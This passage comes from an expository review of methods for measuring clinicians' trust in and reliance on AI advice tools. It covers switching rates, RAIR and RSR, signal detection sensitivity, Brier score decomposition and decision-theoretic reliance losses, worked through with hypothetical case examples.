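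Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, offer somewhat more encouraging evidence. They compared two versions of the language model GPT-o3, only one of which could search the literature and use other tools. Three physicians assessed the written reasoning in 315 cases and preferred the tool-using version's in 84%. In 45% of those cases, their main reason was that it cited literature or guidelines.

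The physicians also ranked the two versions' final answers, along with an older model's, by how willing they would be to adopt them. The tool-using version was right in about 110 cases (35%). The physicians ranked its answer first in all but five of those cases, but in only 49 of the roughly 205 where it was wrong. Their willingness to adopt an answer therefore depended heavily on whether it was correct.

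However, we can't tell how much the citations contributed to this, since a doctor who already knows the right answer can pick it without them. Rankings are also a poor substitute for trust ratings. If all three answers are wrong, one still has to rank first, which Yan and colleagues count as over-reliance. If two answers are right, one has to rank below the other, which they count as aversion to AI. They report that physicians distrusted 53% of the right answers from the version without tools, but many of those answers may have ranked below another right answer.

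### When is a higher rating warranted?

Makers of tools that cite sources can reply that a doctor may reasonably trust a tool more if its answers can be checked, even if it is no more accurate than its rivals, because a mistake does less harm when someone catches it. Suppose two tools are each wrong in 20 of 100 cases, but one has links that let doctors catch half of its errors. Only ten of that tool's errors then go uncaught, so it deserves more trust.

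We treat colleagues in much the same way. A pharmacist who cites a guideline page is easier to correct than one who appeals to experience. Citing the page is also some evidence of care, because anyone can look it up. On this view, the increase in trust ratings in the oncology trial could be a sensible response to a real advantage, and it would be unfair to compare it with a placebo effect.

I think this reply is right, but only if checking exposes errors. Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a language-model tool that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. In their study, 46 physicians answered questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer, then kept or changed their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

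Three physicians judged the sources for 192 of the questions. CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. These percentages imply that 24 of the 192 answers were wrong, and that checking the sources cast doubt on 13 of the wrong answers and 25 of the 168 right ones. The check therefore flagged about half of the errors, which justifies more trust in the answers that pass it.

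The other 11 wrong answers passed it, and errors like these are dangerous. When physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported CORA. When physicians had been wrong and CORA was right, however, they switched to the right answer 76.9% of the time if they saw support and 34% of the time if they didn't.

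The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians may have judged CORA's sources more generously because they already found its answer persuasive.

The study also made checking much more likely than it would be on a ward. Physicians had to judge every source before they could continue, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. In ordinary use, they could skip the sources, as some clinicians in Naiseh's research skipped explanations. Links could make a doctor trust the tool enough to stop opening them. The doctor would then miss the errors, and the extra trust would no longer be justified.

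To support the makers' reply, a trial like the one by Adams and colleagues would need an independent verdict on whether each recommendation was right, preferably from experts who hadn't seen the linked sources. It would also need to report trust separately for right and wrong recommendations. If fact-checking helps clinicians catch errors, their trust in the wrong recommendations should fall, or at least rise much less than their trust in the right ones.

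Records of which links clinicians opened would help show whether checking was responsible. If trust in wrong recommendations fell only among clinicians who opened the relevant source, that would support the makers' explanation. However, careful clinicians may be both more likely to open links and better at spotting errors. The trial should also record clinicians' decisions.

It would help to also ask clinicians how accurate they think the tool is, as a percentage. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment on textual and visual explanations in clinical decision support, asked participants for this estimate as well as whether they trusted the AI. If a tool is right 80% of the time, source links that raise the average estimate from 60% to 78% correct an underestimate, but links that raise it from 78% to 95% mislead people into overestimating its accuracy.

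Researchers have to vary the citations to find out whether clinicians respond to what the sources say or only to their presence. Chanda and colleagues propose showing clinicians right and wrong recommendations with supporting evidence, evidence that only matches the topic, contradictory evidence, or no citations. If clinicians check the sources, contradictory evidence should lower their trust below its level with no citations, and evidence that only matches the topic should add little. If every kind of citation raises trust by a similar amount, clinicians are responding to the presence of citations rather than to their content.

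## How is reliance measured from what clinicians do?

Researchers can record what clinicians decide instead of asking whether they trust a tool. But a decision that matches the tool's advice doesn't always show reliance. If a radiologist and an AI tool both report pneumonia, the radiologist may have followed the tool or may have spotted the pneumonia unaided. To tell which happened, a researcher needs some idea of what the radiologist would have decided alone.

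### Deciding once or twice

In a two-step protocol, clinicians look at a case and record a decision, then see the tool's advice and decide again. In a one-step protocol, they see the case and the advice together and decide once. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two or more steps and four used one, so at least two experiments used both.

A one-step protocol shows how often final decisions match right and wrong advice, but not whether anyone changed their mind. Adding a comparison group that gets no advice helps a little. Suppose a tool flags a set of cases as pneumonia. If clinicians diagnose pneumonia in 70% of those cases when they can see the flag and 60% when they can't, the flag probably accounts for the difference, but the comparison doesn't show which decisions it changed.

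A two-step protocol shows each change of mind, but committing to an answer first may alter how people treat the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared one-step and two-step protocols in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists who checked 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own findings. The one-step group marked 71% of the findings the AI had flagged, and the two-step group marked 65%.

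Some of this extra agreement was with incorrect AI output. On the findings where experts were most likely to agree on the answer, the one-step group was slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%). These gaps are small, and the study had few participants. The two-step group also rated the AI as less useful, so the protocol can affect opinions of a tool as well as reliance on it.

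*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, reports an average score of 85% for those who received the AI's opinion first and 82% for those who received it second, which was not a significant difference. However, the first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9%. A two-step experiment may therefore give a poor estimate of how clinicians will use a tool that shows its answer as soon as they open the patient's record.

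### The main measures

A hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases shows how the usual measures work. The tool is right in 80 of them. Before seeing its advice, the clinician is right in 50 of those 80 cases and in 10 of the other 20. The two therefore disagree in 40 cases, 30 where the tool is right and 10 where it is wrong. After seeing the advice, the clinician switches to the tool's answer in 15 of the 30 cases where the tool is right and in 3 of the 10 where it is wrong, and doesn't change any answer the tool agrees with.

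| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final decisions ÷ all decisions | (50 + 15 + 7) ÷ 100 = 72% |
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | (50 + 15 + 10 + 3) ÷ 100 = 78% |
| Switching | Switches to the tool's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 18 ÷ 40 = 45% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Correct final decisions in those cases ÷ initial disagreements | (15 + 7) ÷ 40 = 55% |
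| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where the clinician was first wrong and the tool right | 15 ÷ 30 = 0.50 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where the clinician was first right and the tool wrong | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 |

The advice raised the clinician's accuracy from 60% to 72%, which is still below the 80% that the tool would have achieved alone.

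Agreement and switching show how much people go along with a tool, but not whether they should. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. People who had underestimated their own scores agreed with the AI in 70% of decisions and switched in 50% of disagreements. People who had judged their scores correctly did so almost as often, at 69% and 53%. But the first group got 72% of the questions right and had an RSR of 0.67, compared with 61% and 0.41 for the second. Some of the accuracy difference comes from how people were sorted, because a high scorer has more room to underestimate.

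*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAIR and RSR. RAIR measures how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and RSR measures how often they keep their own right answer when the AI is wrong. Researchers need both, because a clinician who always follows the tool has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who always ignores it has the reverse.

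A combined score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people changed how often they follow right advice or how often they override wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Explanations made people follow the AI more, with no sign that they became better at telling right advice from wrong.

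RSR often depends on very few cases. In the 100-case example, it is calculated from only ten decisions, so one more mistaken switch would lower it from 0.70 to 0.60. The problem gets worse as tools improve, because a tool that is right 95% of the time produces only five wrong answers per 100 cases.

Researchers can get round this by including extra cases where the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues had people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a model that was 86% accurate. They chose the 16 reviews so that the advice was wrong in half of them. This gave them more chances to observe self-reliance, but the advice participants saw was much less accurate than the model's advice overall. Accuracy and agreement in such an experiment are therefore poor guides to what would happen in ordinary use.

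Neither RAIR nor RSR can replace accuracy, because good reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, and they work out the answer themselves when it is wrong. Avery's accuracy rises from 80% alone to 82% with the AI, and Blake's rises from 50% to 55%. Both rely on the AI nearly perfectly, but most people would still prefer Avery to read their scan.

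### Eight combinations, three sets of labels

The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of labelling these combinations. Ten of the experiments they reviewed used the traditional view, ten used the appropriateness view and two used the dominance view. The last column of the table shows where the 100 cases fall.

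| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 15 |
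| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 50 |

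The traditional view is based only on whether the clinician's final decision matched right or wrong advice, regardless of the first decision. The appropriateness view, the source of RAIR and RSR, includes only cases where the clinician and the tool initially disagreed. In the dominance view, Cabitza and colleagues label all eight combinations by whether the outcome was good or bad. Their wording is confusing because "beneficial over-reliance" means switching to right advice.

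The choice of view greatly changes the result. On the traditional view, the clinician in the example followed 13 of the 20 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 65%. On the appropriateness view, the clinician gave up a right answer in 3 of 10 cases, a rate of 30%. Another formula, in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review, divides those three cases by all 40 disagreements, giving 7.5%. A maker could truthfully publish any of these figures, so readers need to check what the researchers divided by.

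A face-matching experiment shows how this can mislead. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 members of the public whether two photos showed the same person. Some pairs came with the AI's answer. For others, participants decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of decisions when it came with the photos and in 0.9% when it came afterwards.

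Comparing the over-reliance rates of 2.12% with immediate advice and 0.9% with later advice is unfair, because the higher figure includes mistakes that participants would have made anyway. In another 1.92% of decisions in the later-advice condition, participants made the same mistake as the AI on their own, so they never saw its advice. Including these, 2.82% of final decisions with later advice matched a wrong AI answer, which is more than with immediate advice.

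The appropriateness view is better for studying whether advice misleads clinicians, because it doesn't blame the tool for errors they had already made. Its serious drawback for testing transparency is that RAIR and RSR leave out one of the best things an explanation could do, which is to help a clinician catch an error that the tool also made. For example, a doctor and a tool might both miss a fracture, but the tool's heat map highlights the wrong bone, so the doctor looks again and finds the fracture. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because they regard them as collaboration, not reliance. Researchers who test explanations should count them separately.

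### Too little switching, or switching in the wrong cases?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. In some experiments, people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet when researchers counted the errors, they attributed most of the loss to over-reliance, meaning that people accepted wrong advice.

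Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and compare it with the rate for an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The clinician in the 100-case example switches to the tool's answer in 45% of disagreements. The tool is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so a clinician who can't tell good advice from bad should switch every time, and one who can tell perfectly should switch in those 30 cases, or 75%. Because 45% is below both rates, the clinician under-relies on the tool by this definition, despite following 65% of its wrong advice.

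Guo and colleagues separate the harm of switching too often or too rarely from the harm of switching in the wrong cases. A clinician who could spot every error but still switched only 18 times would switch only when the advice was right. That clinician would be right in 28 of the 40 disagreements, 18 by switching and 10 by keeping a right answer. The other 12 would be errors from switching too rarely. The real clinician was right in only 22, so switching in the wrong cases caused six more errors.

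Spotting every error is an unrealistic standard, because clinicians often can't tell from the available information which answer is right. A clinician who picked 18 cases at random would be right in 19 disagreements on average. The real clinician was right in 22, which is a little better, but with only 40 disagreements the difference could easily be luck. Signal detection theory is another way to separate willingness to switch from skill in choosing when to switch.

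### Reliance on numerical advice

Some tools give a number, such as a drug dose or the age of a fetus, and clinicians can move part of the way towards it. The usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a fetus is 20 weeks old. The tool's estimate is 24 weeks, and the sonographer revises theirs to 23. The weight of advice is (20 − 23) ÷ (20 − 24), or 0.75, because the sonographer moved three-quarters of the way toward the tool's estimate. A value of 0 means the person kept their original estimate, and 1 means they fully adopted the tool's. Negative values mean they moved away from the advice, and values above 1 mean they went past it.

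The measure becomes unstable when the first estimate and the advice are close together. If the sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, the tool estimates 20.1 and the sonographer's final estimate is 20.5, the weight of advice is 5. The sonographer changed the estimate by only half a week, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the tool. If nine other cases each had a weight of 0.5, this one would raise the average from 0.5 to 0.95.

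In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a study of fetal age, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) left out cases where the clinician's first estimate was less than a week from the model's. They treated these cases as agreement because the model gave its estimates as ranges of about two weeks. Such a cut-off is sensible, but researchers should choose it before they see the results, since it can change the average considerably.

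Weight of advice doesn't show whether the clinician should have followed the advice. Numerical estimates also have no obvious cutoff between right and wrong. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compare the model's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate. If the model was closer to the truth, moving towards its estimate is appropriate reliance and not doing so is under-reliance. If the model was no closer, moving towards its estimate is over-reliance and not doing so is appropriate.

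The relative definition avoids an arbitrary cut-off for correctness, but it can penalise good decisions. Suppose a fetus is 22 weeks old. The sonographer first estimates 21 weeks, the model estimates 24, and the sonographer then revises the estimate to 22. Under the relative definition this is over-reliance, because the model's error was larger than the sonographer's. Nicolson and colleagues say explicitly that they judge whether the move was justified, not whether the estimate improved. But when two estimates err in opposite directions, a compromise is often better than either, and a sonographer who makes one has used the advice well.

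The definition also counts a move of one day the same as a move of three weeks. In this study, clinicians gave their first and second estimates at least 24 hours apart. The gap may have made them less attached to their first answers, but people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, so some of the movement towards the model may have been ordinary inconsistency. Researchers could measure that inconsistency with a group that made both estimates without advice.

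### What the measures miss

Clinicians can agree with an AI on most decisions while relying on it almost not at all. In the two-step group that Fogliato and colleagues studied, final decisions matched the AI's on 89% of findings, but the radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 first decisions after seeing its output. Most of the agreement came from the radiologists and the AI both leaving absent findings unmarked, since the AI flagged only 11% of all findings.

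In the 100-case example, too, the clinician and the tool agreed in 60 cases before any advice appeared, so only 18 of the 78 final agreements involved a change of mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when a clinician's first decision matches the advice. The tool may still have made the clinician more confident or saved a call to a colleague, but these measures don't record either effect.

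Advice can also be partly right. Suppose the tool in the blood-thinner example correctly recommends keeping the patient on the drug, but the reduced dose it suggests is still too high. The doctor continues the drug and lowers the dose further. A yes-or-no measure would have to label the advice as right or wrong and the doctor as following or rejecting it, so it could not show that the doctor was right to follow one part and reject the other.

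Raees and Papangelis warn that most reliance measures assume one right answer and a simple choice to accept or reject the AI's advice, whereas the output of generative AI often has no single right answer. Researchers can split a recommendation into parts, such as the drug, the dose and the follow-up tests, and score each one. They then have to decide how much each part matters, because a wrong dose is more likely to kill someone than a late follow-up test is. Adding many easy parts would also raise agreement, as the absent findings did in the X-ray study.

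A third problem is that following advice can be reasonable and still turn out badly. Suppose two patients have identical records, and a tool predicts that neither will return to hospital within a month, but one does. If we judge by outcomes, the doctor was right to follow the tool for one patient and wrong for the other, although nothing distinguished them at the time. *In Search of Verifiability* makes this argument with two identical loan applications. It proposes judging reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, regardless of how the case turned out.

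By that standard, if the clinician in the 100 cases knew only that the tool was right 80% of the time and that their own accuracy was 60%, they should have followed the tool in every case. None of the 20 resulting errors would count as over-reliance. This seems fairer to the clinician, but researchers must decide what the clinician should have known. If the tool's error was clear from a scan, its average accuracy would be a weak justification for following it.

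I think outcomes are still the better measure for comparing groups on the same cases, because bad luck in those cases affects both groups. They work poorly for judging one doctor on a handful of decisions, especially when the tool predicts future events instead of identifying existing disease.

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from people with no relevant training. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers paid to do short online tasks. Their lack of training may matter a great deal. People answering logic questions for He and colleagues switched in 45% of disagreements, and those comparing faces for Kokje and colleagues switched in 44%, whereas the veterinary radiologists revised only about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI first disagreed.

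The tasks differed too much to attribute the whole gap to expertise. But a novice who gets a logic question wrong may have little basis for judging the AI's answer, whereas a radiologist can look at the X-ray again, check the patient's history or ask a colleague. An RAIR of 0.50 might therefore be respectable for a crowd worker but worrying for a specialist. There are too few studies of clinicians to say what a normal score would be.

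## How can better calibration be told apart from greater liking?

A clinician who comes to like a tool more will usually accept more of its advice, right or wrong. A clinician who gets better at judging the advice will accept more of the right advice, less of the wrong advice, or both. A wider gap between the two acceptance rates therefore indicates that clinicians have become better at telling right advice from wrong, while a similar rise in both rates indicates that the new feature has made the tool more persuasive.

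Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found the pattern expected from greater liking. In their study, 131 students and online participants classified images, first alone and then in a later session with advice that supposedly came from an AI. People who reported more trust in the AI used its advice more, whether it was right or wrong. They gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39).

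### Separating skill from willingness

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who check AI output, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) built on that work to study how people take advice from AI.

The method uses only cases where the tool disagrees with the clinician's first decision. A switch to correct advice counts as a hit, and a switch to wrong advice counts as a false alarm. The hit rate, H, therefore equals RAIR, and the false-alarm rate, F, equals 1 minus RSR.

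The theory assumes that each piece of advice strikes the clinician as more or less believable, and that the clinician switches when it seems believable enough. Right advice tends to seem more believable, but some wrong advice is very convincing. Two numbers describe the result:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the clinician can tell right advice from wrong, and is 0 if they can't. The criterion, c, is how believable advice has to be before the clinician switches. It is positive for clinicians who are reluctant to switch and negative for those who switch readily.

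Suppose a maker tests two new interfaces on the 100 cases from the previous section. Interface A adds a fluent written rationale to every recommendation. Interface B shows the patient data the tool relied on.

| | Original | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 15 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Agreement with the tool | 78% | 86% | 83% |
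| Accuracy | 72% | 76% | 79% |
| d′ | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.16 |

Both interfaces raise agreement and accuracy, but only B raises d′. With A, the clinician becomes more willing to switch to the tool's advice but no better at picking out wrong advice. A maker who measured only agreement would prefer A, and one who measured only accuracy could report that both had worked.

A's gain depends on the tool being right in most disagreements. Suppose another hospital uses the tool on different patients, and the tool is right in only 10 of 40 disagreements. If clinicians switch at the same rates, they will be right in 26 of these with the original interface (5 by switching and 21 by keeping their own answer), 22 with A and 31 with B. A would then lead to four fewer correct decisions than the original interface, instead of four more.

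Subtracting F from H is simpler than calculating d′, but the difference also depends on how willing people are to switch. If a clinician with the sensitivity that B produces became compliant enough to accept 80% of wrong advice, the theory predicts that they would accept about 99% of right advice. The gap would shrink from 50 percentage points to 19, even though the clinician's ability to tell right advice from wrong, which d′ measures, had not changed.

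Peters and Scharlau's experiment also shows that a general warning can have little effect. They told some participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These participants switched to right advice in 74% of disagreements and to wrong advice in 34%, compared with 74% and 35% for everyone else. The warning therefore barely changed participants' willingness to follow advice or their skill at telling right advice from wrong (d′ was about 1.05 in both groups).

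Some researchers define a hit the other way round. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, counts catching an error as a hit and changing a true statement as a false alarm. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative c can mean that a clinician is compliant or suspicious, depending on the definition.

### Where d′ can mislead

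A higher d′ doesn't guarantee less harm, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Compared with the original interface, A adds six good switches and two bad ones. This reduces overall harm only if a bad switch does less than three times as much harm as a missed good one.

Suppose the tool recommends sending patients with chest pain home. Following that advice spares a patient a night in hospital if it is right, but may send home someone who is having a heart attack if it is wrong. A would be dangerous here despite its higher accuracy. B would still be an improvement, since it adds six good switches and removes a bad one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore bases the best criterion on harms and benefits, and defines over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes.

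Like RSR, d′ can depend on very few cases. With B, one more wrong switch would lower d′ from 1.37 to 1.05, and one fewer would raise it to 1.81. Even the improvement from 0.52 to 1.37 could easily be due to chance.

If the clinician rejected all ten pieces of wrong advice, F would be 0 and d′ would be infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of switches and 1 to the number of cases, which would give F = 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.05. Peters and Scharlau combined a correction of this kind with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each person's d′. The range is wider when the person has seen few errors, so readers can see how weak the evidence is.

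The formulas also assume that impressions of right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width. If right advice produces more varied impressions than wrong advice, a new interface that only makes clinicians more willing to switch can lower d′, which could make it seem to have damaged their judgment.

Pooling decisions from different clinicians causes a similar problem. Suppose one doctor accepts 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice, while a more compliant colleague accepts 98% and 50%. Each has a d′ of about 2, but the d′ calculated from their average rates is only 1.8. An explanation that made the two doctors equally compliant could therefore raise the pooled d′ without improving either doctor's judgment. Researchers can avoid this by estimating d′ for each clinician separately, if each has seen enough wrong advice.

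A higher d′ also doesn't establish that clinicians learned anything from the explanation. The explanation may just have made them look at the scan again, and a second look alone can correct some mistakes. That would still help patients, but a prompt to look again might help them as much. A comparison group that takes a second look without the explanation would help separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of looking again.

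### Scoring stated probabilities

A decision to switch reveals only whether the advice seemed believable enough. Case-by-case ratings of how likely the tool is to be right reveal more. The usual way to score them is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the tool was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A clinician who says the tool is 90% likely to be right scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

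Suppose again that the tool is right in 80 of 100 cases. A clinician who says 80% every time, like the first radiologist in the opening section, scores 0.04 on each of the 80 cases the tool gets right and 0.64 on each of the 20 it gets wrong, for an average of 0.16.

A more discerning colleague rates the tool 92% likely to be right in 75 cases and 44% likely in the other 25. Both ratings match the tool's accuracy, since it is right in 69 of the 75 cases (92%) and 11 of the 25 (44%). The colleague's average rating is also 80%, but the Brier score is 0.117.

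In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, researchers group together the cases that received the same rating.

- Reliability is the average squared difference between each group's rating and how often the tool was right in that group. Confusingly, a lower value is better.
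- Resolution is the average squared difference between how often the tool was right in each group and how often it was right overall. A higher value means that the ratings separate right outputs from wrong ones more effectively.
- Uncertainty depends only on the tool. If the tool is right 80% of the time, uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16.

The first two averages give larger groups more weight. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses the clearer names "miscalibration" and "discrimination" for reliability and resolution. It also notes that researchers agree on what the parts mean but still debate their exact form.

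The table adds three other clinicians who rate the same tool.

| Ratings | Average rating | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% every time | 60% | 0.040 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 80% every time | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 95% every time | 95% | 0.023 | 0 | 0.183 |
| 92% in 75 cases, 44% in 25 | 80% | 0 | 0.043 | 0.117 |
| 98% in the same 75 cases, 64% in the same 25 | 89.5% | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.130 |

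Greater liking can improve the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and source links raise a clinician's confidence in its answers from 60% to 80% in every case. The score falls from 0.200 to 0.160 because the clinician has a more accurate view of the tool overall, but the clinician still can't pick out its errors. Only a rise in resolution, the part of the score that measures how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, would be evidence of that skill. A maker who reports a better Brier score should therefore also report its parts.

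The clinician in the last row overrates the tool by almost ten points on average but is still less confident in the cases the tool gets wrong, and scores better than the perfectly calibrated clinician who says 80% every time.

Another measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right output gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Clinicians who give every case the same rating have an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The other two both have an AUC of 0.78, because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. AUC also doesn't assume that ratings follow a bell curve, so it is a useful check on d′.

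*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports both calibration and AUC for people's confidence in a language model's answers. Matching the type of explanation to the model's own confidence improved both. This is stronger evidence that an explanation helps than a rise in average confidence would be.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that an AI's confidence could match its accuracy on average but be much the same for right and wrong answers. A clinician who relied on such confidence figures would have a good idea of the tool's overall accuracy but little idea when to overrule it.

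### Limits of the Brier score

Comparing Brier scores for different tools can badly mislead. A clinician who says 95% every time about a tool that is right 95% of the time scores 0.048, much better than the discerning clinician's 0.117, but only because the tool makes fewer mistakes. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, recommends comparing scores only within the same population and reporting separate measures of calibration. For a test of transparency, that means comparing scores for the same tool on the same cases, with and without the explanation.

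Hoessly also points out that an observed Brier score depends partly on chance, so the worse of two sets of predictions can get the better score in a small sample. Splitting the score makes this problem worse. If a clinician gives a different rating in each of 100 cases, every group contains one case, so the tool's accuracy in each group is either 0% or 100%. Resolution then takes its highest possible value even if the ratings were random. Researchers can combine similar ratings into broader groups, but they should choose the groups in advance.

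The Brier score also gives equal weight to errors that may do very different amounts of harm. If a tool is right 80% of the time, a clinician who always puts its chance of being right at 95% gets the same score as one who always says 65%, even though overtrust might kill a patient while undertrust might only lead to an extra test.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives the example of a condition that affects 20% of patients and is deadly if missed but easy to treat. One test catches 95% of cases but flags half of the healthy patients, while another catches only 50% of cases but flags just 5% of healthy patients. The test that misses half of the deadly cases gets the better Brier score (0.14 against 0.41), mainly because most patients are healthy.

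Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead. This measure counts the patients a test correctly identifies and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by how harmful they are compared with a missed case. If missing the condition is 19 times as bad as treating someone needlessly, the sensitive test has the higher net benefit, 0.169 against 0.098. Researchers can weigh good and bad switches in the same way, as in the chest-pain example.

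Finally, researchers need to record clinicians' decisions as well as their ratings, because clinicians may doubt an output and follow it anyway, like the junior doctor with the sepsis alert. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people both to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference.

### How much accuracy does each problem cost?

The previous section used Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic framework to divide the original clinician's avoidable errors into 12 from switching too rarely (the reliance loss) and 6 from switching in the wrong cases (the discrimination loss).

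The table compares the losses for all three interfaces. For each interface, the losses add up to the gap between the clinician's accuracy and a benchmark, the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker. The benchmark is 90% for an ideal decision-maker who can spot every error, because the clinician and the tool are both wrong in ten cases.

| | Original | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 18 | 26 | 23 |
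| Best possible accuracy with that many switches | 78% | 86% | 83% |
| Actual accuracy | 72% | 76% | 79% |
| Reliance loss (percentage points) | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Discrimination loss (percentage points) | 6 | 10 | 4 |

To compare studies, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the benchmark and a baseline. The baseline is the better of two results, one from always following the tool and the other from always keeping one's own answer. Here it is 80%, so the difference is 10 points.

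Interface A reduces the reliance loss by 8 points but increases the discrimination loss by 4, while B reduces both. A's discrimination loss rises even though d′ stays the same, because clinicians who switch more often have more opportunities to switch in the wrong case. A rise in discrimination loss therefore doesn't prove that clinicians have become worse judges.

A maker may need to improve a tool differently depending on whether people follow it too often or follow it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations improved their results when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their results only slightly. Most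 of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Helping people spot the AI's errors could therefore have improved their results much more than telling them to rely on it less.

In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss than people who saw the AI's prediction together with the case, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Deciding first seems to have brought how much people relied on the AI closer to the ideal without helping them choose when to rely on it.

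One advantage of the framework is that researchers can measure results with a payoff instead of accuracy, so that a missed heart attack counts for far more than a needless night in hospital. They then have to say how much more, which is difficult, but using plain accuracy means assuming that the two are equally bad.

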